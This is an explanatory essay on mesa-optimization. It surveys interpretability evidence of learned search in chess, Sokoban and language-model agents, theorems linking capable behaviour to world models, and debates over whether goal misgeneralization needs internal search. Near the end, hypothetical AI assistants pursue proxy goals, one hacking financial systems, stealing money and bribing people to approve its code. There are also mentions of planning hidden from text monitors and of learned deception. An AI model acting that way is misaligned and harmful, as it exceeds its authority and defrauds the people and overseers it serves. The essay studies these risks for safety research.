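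Jenner and colleagues showed that the network looks ahead, but they didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which they said one might call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network does consider several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

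But the look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final layer chose a different, usually quieter one. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed the look-ahead working normally in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Someone who assumed that the look-ahead controlled the network's play would have predicted the wrong move in these positions.

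### How a Sokoban network builds a route

The most detailed evidence of search comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. These networks are *recurrent*, meaning that they feed their activations back into themselves. They run through their three layers three times before each move. Their *model-free* training rewarded good play, but the designers built in no planner and no model of how the game works.

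In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these readings trace a planned route. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the extra time to search.

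They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to make the network plan the long one. This worked 90–99% of the time for the player's route and 56–81% of the time for a box's route, depending on the layer. Random changes of a similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of this design produces its routes. The network's three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The paper reports that 59 of these channels store routes. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions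 at different times.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks possible first moves at the boxes and possible last moves at the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers to continue in a straight line and turns mainly when it can't.
3. If a route hits a wall, a negative number appears there and spreads back along the route. This weakens the route and lets an alternative grow.
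4. If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account with several interventions:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves | The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% |
| Do the same to 37 of the route channels, chosen at random | It fell by 41.3% |
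| Do the same to the 37 other channels | It fell by 10.5% |
| Change the box-route channels to force a different move | Worked 86.3% of the time |
| Change the player-route channels to force a different move | Worked 53.2% of the time |
| Make the negative numbers at obstacles positive | Kept the network from weakening the route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones |

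The player-route channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which partly explains their lower score. Interventions based on probes worked less well, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues think they did worse because the probes also relied on channels that were only correlated with the moves.

The network had trained on 10-by-10 levels, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they reached the target. The account also helped the researchers fix this failure by multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

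### What the Sokoban network is optimizing

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and that such systems therefore exist. The evidence for search is strong. The network builds possible routes, drops bad ones and chooses among the rest, and the interventions show that these routes control its moves. Its weights also contain part of a model of the game, including where a push will move a box.

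The network's objective is harder to identify. In training, it received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the numbers in the route channels as scores. High numbers spread from the targets, negative ones spread from obstacles, and the network picks the route with the highest numbers. But these scores don't include the penalty for each step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it connects the box to the target sooner.

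They tested this on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They set the activations so that the network had already planned all but the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When they left three squares of the long route unfinished and two of the short one, it chose the short one.

The network's objective may be to connect the box to the target by any route, which would differ from the training objective. Or its objective may favour short routes, but it searches for them with a crude method that usually works. Both interpretations fit the experiment. The preference for short routes comes from how the routes grow, and the network has no separately stored objective that could show which interpretation is right.

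The network is therefore a less clear case than the planner on the board, which stores its goal in one place. It meets the search definition if an objective can be spread across the procedure that builds and compares options, but only in part if the objective has to be a separate, readable score. Inspecting the network was useful either way, because it let the researchers predict a choice that nobody would expect from watching the network solve ordinary levels. But they had to set the activations by hand to produce that choice.

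Their account of the network is also incomplete. They can't explain when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They studied only one network design and one game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether networks in general learn to plan.

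### Fitting a model while reading

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues had earlier claimed to find mesa-optimizers in *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. They found that the networks fit a small model to each sequence while processing it, without changing their own weights.

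In the simplest case, this small model multiplies the current item by a number Φ to predict the next one. It tries to minimize

*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ (next item − Φ × current item)²

where the sum covers the items read so far. Suppose the sequence begins 1, 2, 4 and Φ starts at 0. The slope of *L* is then −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from Φ gives 1, so the prediction for the next item is 4. Two more steps raise Φ to 1.5 and then 1.75, with predictions of 6 and 7. Further steps approach the correct answer, 8.

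Networks with a single simplified layer learned to perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The prediction errors of deeper networks nearly matched those of a more elaborate version of gradient descent run for one step per layer. These results depend on the training data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer network will learn gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, and finds that it generally won't learn plain gradient descent otherwise.

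These networks search through values of Φ, but only to improve their predictions. They can revise a guess from 7 to 8, but the next number in the sequence is the same with or without them, so an outcome measure applied to the sequence would give them 0 bits. The Sokoban network, by contrast, changes where the boxes end up. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore don't count von Oswald and colleagues' result as an example of a system acting like an agent.

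### A language model finding its way across a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, studies OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it tries to reach a goal on a simulated grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no inner walls to a full maze. The model saw the whole grid as text and wrote out some reasoning before each move.

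About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids, compared with 79% on the largest and 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

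The researchers then probed the model's activations for a map of the grid. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a flexible probe correctly labeled about 70–75% of squares as, for example, a wall or the goal. A simpler, linear probe correctly labeled only 39%. The flexible probe's score is weaker evidence that the activations contain a map than the same score from a linear probe would be, because a more flexible probe can compute more of the labels itself.

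On average, 58% of the model's non-optimal moves would have been optimal on the map the probe recovered. The researchers suggest that many of its errors came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but some of these matches could be coincidence. Across all moves, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the recovered map, so the model's behaviour fit the real grid better.

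Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves before the model has written anything.

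To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers patched in activations from grids where the model or the goal was on a different square. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once did. The information may be spread across layers, or the model may not use it in the form that the probes found. Neither the probes nor the patching tested whether the model compares alternative routes.

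### Search written out as text

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes compare alternatives in that text. A model might write down one route, reject it because a wall blocks it, and try another. Researchers can see this without a probe. Hanna and Ameisen worry more about planning that never appears in the text, because a person or program monitoring the text would miss it.

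Whether search done in writing counts as internal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose a controller on the board has a notepad. At each step, a fixed network reads the notes and adds to them, first proposing a route, then checking it, then crossing it out if it fails. The network might do no search within any single step, but together with the notepad it does what the planner does, with the notes serving as memory. Since the network and notepad together choose the token's moves, it makes sense to count this as internal search. The same reasoning applies to a language model and the text it writes for itself.

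Leela as a whole certainly searches, but its usual search program also runs outside its network, and programmers wrote that program and decided how it scores moves. Developers likewise decide how to search when they write a script that generates a hundred answers and keeps the one that passes a test. In a reasoning model's text, by contrast, training has shaped how the model proposes and rejects options. Sandmann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, feeds successful chains of reasoning back into the model. The model could therefore learn to judge options by something other than the training objective, which is what Hubinger and colleagues feared mesa-optimizers would do.

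A model's written reasoning has some of the same limits as a probe, because the model could list several options after its activations have already settled on one. A researcher could test this by editing the text, for instance by removing the reason for rejecting a route, and seeing whether the choice changes. In the grid experiment, the model's move was almost certain by the time it finished reasoning, but the probe predicted only 66.5% of these moves, so a probe can miss information that is present.

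Even if the written comparison determines the choice, the text may not reveal the objective. A model can write that it is looking for the shortest route, but its activations determine which routes it proposes and accepts. If it proposes only routes that pass a key, it will always reach the key, even if every comparison it writes is correct.

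## When capable behaviour implies internal structure

Finding search in a network's activations takes a lot of work, and each finding covers only one or a few networks. A theorem showing that every robustly successful system must search internally could replace much of that work. Outcome measures and the search definition would then pick out the same systems, and a safety team could infer the mechanism from the behaviour.

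*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) describes what such a theorem would look like. Its premise would be that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, which is close to Flint's idea of an optimizing system. Its conclusion would be that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth defines a search process as a component that takes in a goal, returns a plan and exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. This definition is looser than Hubinger and colleagues' because the component doesn't have to list options and score them one by one, but stricter because it limits what the component can exchange with the rest of the system. For Wentworth, proving that a system behaves *as if* it had these parts is not enough.

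*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* turns this into a procedure. It runs every policy from a large class in every environment of a varied class, discards the policies that perform badly, and examines the internal structure of the rest. The structure of interest is a world model that learns from observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

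### Look-up tables and wall-followers

For any policy that performs well, some look-up table makes the same moves. If the class of policies includes every possible table, selecting for performance alone cannot exclude them all.

One way to remove them is to limit how long a policy's description can be. The table on the board needs only 16 entries because the token's current square determines the right move. But suppose there are invisible walls, so that a controller has to remember where its moves have failed. A table then needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. With 16 squares, there are 16 sequences of length one, 256 of length two and about 17 million of length six. (This assumes that someone might shove the token anywhere between moves. Otherwise, many of the sequences can't occur.)

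Naming one of five moves takes about 2.3 bits, so the original 16-entry table takes up only 37 bits, and any planner would be longer. If a planner takes 10,000 bits, a table that uses the whole history is longer than the planner by the third turn, when it has 4,368 rows. The planner stays the same length however long the run lasts. A length limit therefore excludes tables only when runs are long and the right move depends on the past. Any limit that allows the planner also allows the 16-entry table.

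The other way is to add environments. A planner may be able to handle situations that a finite table doesn't list. Varied environments are also necessary because a length limit doesn't rule out short policies, such as following the left-hand wall, which solves every loop-free maze. That policy can circle forever if the goal is beside a wall that isn't connected to the one it is following, so including such mazes rules it out. Even then, a policy that moves at random will eventually get through any finite maze, so the performance measure also has to count time.

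The post describes a hoped-for theorem that would establish how much agent structure a policy must have, given its length, how long it ran and how close it came to ideal performance. Nobody has proved it, and the post doesn't even call it a conjecture, because "agent structure" and most of the other terms still lack definitions. A proof would also leave open what the surviving agents want, since a policy can score well on one utility function while pursuing a similar one.

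### Possible counterexamples

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Flint suggested some systems that steer the world without planning, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough or a script that exploits a software flaw to take over computers across the internet. Another commenter replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and someone patches the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another flaw. Natural selection is harder to dismiss because it does adapt. One could describe its organisms' DNA as a world model and their choice of mates as a very short-sighted planner, but both commenters were uneasy about this.

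Flint also described a planner with no separate world model. It starts with any plan, then repeatedly samples possible worlds, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better in them. Flint expected it to reach the same plan as a system that first works out what the world is probably like, but its memory would never contain an overall picture of the world. The planner still searches through plans, so it is a counterexample only to the claim that capable behaviour requires a separate world model. It would generally need more computation than a system that models the world first, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient systems keep modelling and planning separate.

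### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved that any successful regulator, including the brain, must have a world model.

In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. The proof has two steps:

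1. Suppose an optimal regulator, faced with the same state, sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. If it always produced whichever of the two was more common overall, the entropy would be lower, so it wasn't optimal after all. Each state must therefore lead to a single outcome.
2. Several responses might lead to that outcome, and the regulator could choose among them at random. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulators always respond to the same state in the same way.

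So "model" means only that the state determines the response. The blind controller that sweeps the token into the corner with six fixed moves leaves no entropy in the outcome, so it counts as a model of the board, as does the look-up table, even though the controller has no information about where the token is. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that reveals little about models. The slogan's "every" is also wrong, since Conant and Ashby acknowledged that needlessly complex regulators can be optimal without being models.

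Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repaired the theorem by adding a delay. The regulator receives information about the system and must store what it needs before learning which task it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, a regulator that performs optimally on all of them while storing as little as possible must store something equivalent to the correct probabilities for the system's state.

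For example, suppose a controller on the board with joined edges observes the token once and later receives a target. If the target is always a row, the controller has to store only the token's row, which takes 2 bits. If the target can be any square, it has to store all 4 bits. We can therefore infer what the controller stores from its success, but not whether it searches.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that still applies to every successful regulator but has a weaker conclusion than the original. It shows that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation, as in Dennett's intentional stance.

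### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a much stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time.
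- The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and doesn't act randomly.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as "reach this square eventually" or "be on that square next turn", or a choice between several such sequences.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

We can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices, without considering the agent's internal design or training.

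Suppose the board is slippery, and moving up from a certain square works 70% of the time. To estimate this number, we give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can first move left, then try the slippery move ten times and succeed *at most* *k* times. Or it can first move right, then make the same ten tries and succeed *more than* *k* times. The best agent chooses whichever is more likely. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so when *k* is 6 it moves right. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so when *k* is 7 it moves left. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. We only need to see the agent's first move for each *k*, so it never has to make the ten tries. Repeating this for every square and move gives a model of the whole board.

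If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the slippery move, this gives:

| Longest goal (*n*) | Allowed shortfall (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 steps | 0 | 0.065 |
| 101 steps | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 101 steps | 0.9 | 0.205 |
| 901 steps | 0.9 | 0.068 |
| 10,001 steps | 0.1 | 0.007 |

Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on 901-step goals must encode as accurate a model as one that achieves nine tenths of it on 101-step goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If a move has a 1% chance of breaking something, the second-row agent's estimate of that chance could be off by 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might be ignoring the danger entirely.

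The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. If "up" is the only move that can bring the token to the square above, a short-sighted agent with that goal will choose "up" whether it works 99% of the time or 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on goals of this kind puts no limits on how likely a move is to work.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

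### Average performance, hidden states and weak spots

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and allows agents to act randomly. The agents bet on whether a series of actions will lead to a certain observation. If the true chance is 80%, the right bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, so an agent that always bets wrong wins 75% less often than one that always bets right. An agent that wins only 3% less often on such bets must therefore be making the wrong bet 4% of the time.

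Nayebi's result also covers environments that the agent can't fully observe, where it shows that the agent needs memory. Suppose the token is on the same square in two runs, but in one of them the controller has already bumped into an invisible wall above it. The right bet about moving up differs between the runs, so a controller with the same memory in both can't bet well in each. The result requires memory only for distinctions that the tests reward. Bets at even odds reveal only whether an event is more likely than not. To recover the probability, a tester has to compare the event with lotteries at many different odds.

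*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the extraction method to agents that act randomly, as long as δ is below 1/2. Above that, an agent could pick between the two ways of succeeding by flipping a coin, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

Cifuentes's result for hidden states has the odd consequence that success requires information about the board even if every square looks the same to the agent. There is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required tries. Only its first decision matters, and that decision depends on the probability that the tester wants to know. The agent may achieve the goal without ever finding out. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need a model of the underlying board. Cifuentes notes that penalizing slowness might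 also make the result fail.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents can meet Richens and colleagues' standard. They prove that a suboptimal agent without memory can't keep its shortfall below any fixed level as goals get longer. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete a step has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of achieving a goal that requires 500 such steps.

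Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition probability (the chance that a given action in one state leads to another) separately. For transitions that pass, they report an error bound of 0.67 percentage points with goals of 100 steps, compared with 5.31 from the earlier formula. When an agent performs badly, its choices are also consistent with incorrect models of the environment. The test requires knowing the true probability in advance, so it is better suited to checking an agent in a simulator than to exploring an unfamiliar environment.

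In a 625-square maze, the researchers placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and door, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when it had to reach the pen and paper. This agent had an explicit planner that found shortest paths on a map built from limited experience, so it failed in the same way as the planner with an out-of-date map.

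In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) similarly proved that agents able to carry out a set of intentions must have a partial world model, limited to the states and actions that matter for those intentions. For example, a robot that picks up blocks may need to predict what happens when it closes its hand beside a block, but not what happens when it closes its hand far from any block.

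### A model without search

These theorems show that a capable agent's choices contain information about its environment, but they don't show how the agent stores or uses that information. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the best policy for even a single goal contains *n* log *m* bits about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. For 16 squares and five moves, this is 37 bits, the length of the look-up table.

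A larger table could also pass Richens and colleagues' test. With goals of up to 100 tries, extracting the board's probabilities takes about 128,000 either-or goals. A table with an entry for each combination of goal and square, plus one for each first move, would have about two million entries. Someone could fill it in with a planner and then delete the planner. The table's choices would still reveal every probability on the board, even though each move would only be looked up.

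A table for *every* goal is impossible in practice, because this board has more than 10⁴⁸ goals that offer a choice between just two single steps. A system that handles all of them must compute its responses, but not necessarily by searching. On a board without walls, a short rule can compare the token's position with any target square and step toward it, without comparing routes. This rule would fail on a board with walls, and as environments become less regular, search becomes a more plausible explanation for success. But no theorem yet rules out other explanations. Researchers had to examine the Sokoban network's weights and activations to learn that it searches, because its success at solving puzzles didn't establish this.

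Recovering a world model from behaviour also requires knowing the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that the same behaviour otherwise fits many combinations of a goal and a model. The red-following rule, for instance, behaves like an agent that wants the token on red, but also like one that wants the token on the flag and believes the flag is always under the red paint. Moving the paint wouldn't tell us which description was right, because the token would follow it either way.

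## Whether dangerous generalization needs internal search

No theorem rules out capable systems that don't search, so a safety team needs to know whether such systems could also generalize dangerously. Barnett argued in January 2020 that they could, using an agent that runs on a switch statement. The agent repeats one loop. It observes its surroundings, finds the matching item on a fixed list of situations, and carries out the actions listed there. The argument has four steps:

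1. This agent does no search. It never generates alternatives or scores them against an objective.
2. It may tell situations apart by a cue that was reliable in training but isn't reliable afterwards.
3. It can still be highly competent, because an item on the list can call a powerful subroutine, such as one that proves a theorem or computes the fastest route to Paris.
4. A highly competent agent that follows the wrong cue can do serious harm. Dangerous generalization therefore doesn't require a search with the wrong objective.

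### The lander and the red crater

Barnett's example uses Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which an agent fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. A pad is any patch of ground between two flags. In training, the designers paint every pad red and reward the agent for landing on one. The agent could earn that reward with three rules:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
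|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

After training, the pads are blue and a nearby crater is red. The lander steers toward the crater as skilfully as it steered toward the pads in training, and lands in it.

Barnett pointed out that the agent was right about where the red ground was, which was all it tracked. In his view, one could equally say that the agent is mistaken about where the pad is or that it has a different goal from its designers. Learning more about its surroundings might correct a simple mistake, but a sharper camera would only help this lander hit the crater more precisely.

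The example is weak by Barnett's own standard, though. Malign generalization is supposed to be worse than complete failure, but a lander that lost all its skill would probably crash, which is worse than landing softly in a crater. Barnett acknowledged that "catastrophically" might be too strong a word for the soft landing, and replaced the example with a lunar vehicle that drives into the red crater. The new example meets the standard because it would have been better for the vehicle to sit still and wait for instructions.

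*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of failure without requiring search or even an internal goal. The system's behaviour in the new situation must fit some goal other than the intended one, and the system must be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to succeed. The lander qualifies if brief retraining would get it to follow flags instead of red. A heat-seeking missile that chases a decoy flare fails in much the same way, although engineers designed it rather than trained it. *Selection vs Control* suggests that guided missiles steer by formula, not by search.

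*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that such failures are possible. Suppose two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation, but in some other situation everything that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. An agent that skilfully pursues the second goal everywhere will have a perfect training record. If training can produce every skilful agent with a perfect record, it can produce this one. The proof assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its environment, but not that it searches. It doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

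### Whether a list of cases is an objective

Hubinger replied that Barnett's agent is still an optimizer, whose objective depends on a switch statement. Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. He found it more natural to say that this person follows an instruction with two cases than that they maximize the probability of "being a doctor if heads and a lawyer if tails". If the person counts as a maximizer, one could describe even a calculator as maximizing the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display.

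Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal shorten the total description helps distinguish these cases. Once the coin has landed heads, "this person wants to be a doctor" replaces a long list of applications, exams and night shifts, and recording the coin's result adds only one bit, so Hubinger's description works well. For the calculator, the goal is at least as long as the code, so Barnett is right that it adds nothing. The three-rule lander is in between, because "it heads for red" is only slightly shorter than the rules.

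Barnett cared about the wording for much the same reason as Shah, because a tool that looks for a well-defined objective could fail on an agent made of nested conditions inside loops. Hubinger thought a fixed switch would be easy to read, and that understanding the optimization would be most of the difficulty. He was more concerned about systems whose objective and optimization keep changing each other, as seems to happen in people.

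Hubinger's other reply was that simple examples like the lander are easy to construct, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk need optimization. Hubinger was "pretty uncertain" about this.

### When the search is only a subroutine

Another commenter asked whether computing the fastest route to Paris is itself a search. If so, the third step of the argument seems to bring back what the first step excluded. The commenter also described an agent that cries when it is in pain, grins at an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for whatever action will give it the most grandchildren. Adding the two simple rules hardly seems to change the kind of agent it is.

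Barnett answered that the subroutines may search, but the error is in the outer list, which calls the subroutine at the wrong time or gives it the wrong target, and not in the subroutines' search. The commenter had thought the argument was about agents with no search anywhere, and withdrew the objection.

We can build such an agent on the 4-by-4 board by joining the red-following rule to the planner. The rule finds the red square, and the planner works out a route to it. If someone moves the red paint to the corner opposite the flag, this hybrid takes the token there. The error comes from the rule, which picks the wrong square. The planner still finds a correct route, and its objective, reaching the square the rule gives it, is the same as in training.

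Barnett's answer is correct, but it narrows the conclusion. The hybrid shows that a system can generalize dangerously even when nothing is wrong with its search. It doesn't show that a system without search could be competent enough to cause a catastrophe, and the lander is too simple to show that either.

The three prisoners from the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* help show how much search matters. Suppose a workable escape plan takes 160 hours to devise. Alice, who plans for 16 hours a day, will have one in ten days, and Bob, who plans for one hour a day, will have one in 160 days. Both will escape long before the end of a ten-year sentence. Carol, who never plans, will probably still be there. A prisoner needs only one good plan, so the share of the day spent planning affects when the escape happens much more than whether it does.

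Searching for a way to reach a bad goal also partly explains the hybrid's behaviour, since its planner looks for a route to a square that nobody wants it to reach. But Bob's planning starts from his own wish to escape, whereas the hybrid's planner would work equally well for reaching the flag. One would fix the hybrid by changing the rule and leaving the search as it is.

### Whether search is necessary

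The dispute combines three claims: that dangerous generalization requires internal search, that search makes it more likely, and that search makes it easier to find by inspection. Each claim can be true or false separately.

The claim that every dangerous system needs internal search is false, and the lunar vehicle and the missile are counterexamples. Hubinger defended a narrower claim, that *serious* risks require search because nothing else is capable enough. Shah disagreed. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would meet the search definition, but still expected them to be at risk of malign generalization.

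In the 2021 AXRP interview, Filan suggested that a look-up table containing all of a dangerous searcher's choices would be just as dangerous. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to produce one, since the table would have to store the right responses even to situations that never came up in training. Developers use neural networks instead of tables because networks tend to learn simpler functions that carry over to new cases. This is a good argument against tables but not against the red-following rule, which is also a simple function that carries over to new cases. Hubinger also acknowledged that the search definition may not cover every kind of model worth worrying about.

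The commenter who asked about the route to Paris also asked why people evolved to search if bundles of heuristics work as well in complicated environments. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, suggests a possible reason. Evolved instructions had to fit into a small genome, which favours compact methods like search, while current neural networks face no comparable limit. A reader doubted that the genome mattered so much, and argued that heuristics alone would not produce a steam engine. The essay's author gave more credit to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations, than to any individual's skill at searching.

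The author also cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as a system that plays extremely well and very likely doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts. The claim about how AlphaStar chooses its actions was a guess, so the example can't settle the matter.

Whether dangerous generalization needs internal search depends largely on what counts as search. In the essay, search is a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one. Wentworth, in a reply, used the word for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, even if it reasons mostly through analogies and subproblems. When another reader objected that this seemed to include every way of solving problems, Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a few. It is hard to imagine a system outwitting people in many unfamiliar situations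 without search in Wentworth's sense, but only because that definition nearly equates search with the ability to do that. Nobody has shown that dangerous generalization requires search in the essay's narrower sense.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* lists methods ranging from brute-force search, through search guided by heuristics and methods like binary search that exploit a problem's structure, to calculus, decision trees and finally look-up tables. Demski proposes worrying about all of them instead of drawing a line between search and other methods, because equally effective systems are equally concerning whether or not they search.

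### Whether search makes danger more likely

Search could still raise the odds of dangerous generalization, partly by helping a system keep its skill in unfamiliar surroundings. A system that loses its skill as it departs from the intended goal usually does less harm. *Consequentialist Models as a Superset of Mesaoptimizers* argues that the danger comes from competent steering, however a system does it, but suggests that systems without search may lose their skill more often. The board shows how this could happen. Suppose the paint is in the corner opposite the flag and a wall is directly above the red square. The red-following rule gets stuck behind the wall from three starts and reaches the wrong corner from the other 13. The hybrid, if it keeps its map up to date, reaches the wrong corner from all 16.

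Search can also find harmful plans that never came up in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, though the user now wants video calls. A fixed rule could produce those bookings without search. They also imagine a programming assistant whose goal is for people to approve its code. It hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve everything. That takes a long plan for a new situation, and comparing possible plans is an obvious way to find one.

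Systems that don't search might still learn to deceive people. *Consequentialist Models as a Superset of Mesaoptimizers* suggests that they could copy deception from their training data, or that their heuristics for getting results might extend to it. But Demski gives a reason to expect less *systematic* harm from a system that doesn't represent an objective. If such a system learns one bad behaviour, we have little reason to expect its other bad behaviours to serve the same end. For example, the lander goes to red ground, but it won't also jam the radio to stop someone repainting the crater. This argument is about explicit objectives rather than search, and a guided missile may have an explicit objective without searching.

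*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* tentatively agrees that a system that uses search is more likely to generalize catastrophically than an equally capable one that doesn't. This is compatible with Demski's view that equally effective systems are equally concerning, because two systems can be equally capable in training but differ in how much harm they do elsewhere.

The share of the danger that comes from search also depends on how often training produces search, which the essay argues is less often than people think. Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size. The essay's example allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If a network uses some of that capacity to compare options, it has less left for computing a good direct response. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities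 to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Sokoban levels are similar, which may be why the clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban.

In a hypothetical group of 100 trained systems, 10 use internal search, and five of those generalize dangerously, as do nine of the 90 that don't search. The systems that search are five times as likely to generalize dangerously, but a safety team that approved every system that doesn't search would still miss nine of the 14 dangerous ones.

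In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) question whether capable models tend to fail by consistently pursuing one wrong goal. They ran language models from 2025 many times on the same tasks and measured how much of each model's error came from inconsistent results (variance) rather than from repeating the same wrong result (bias). Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer. If written reasoning is a kind of search, more search did not make these models' errors more consistent.

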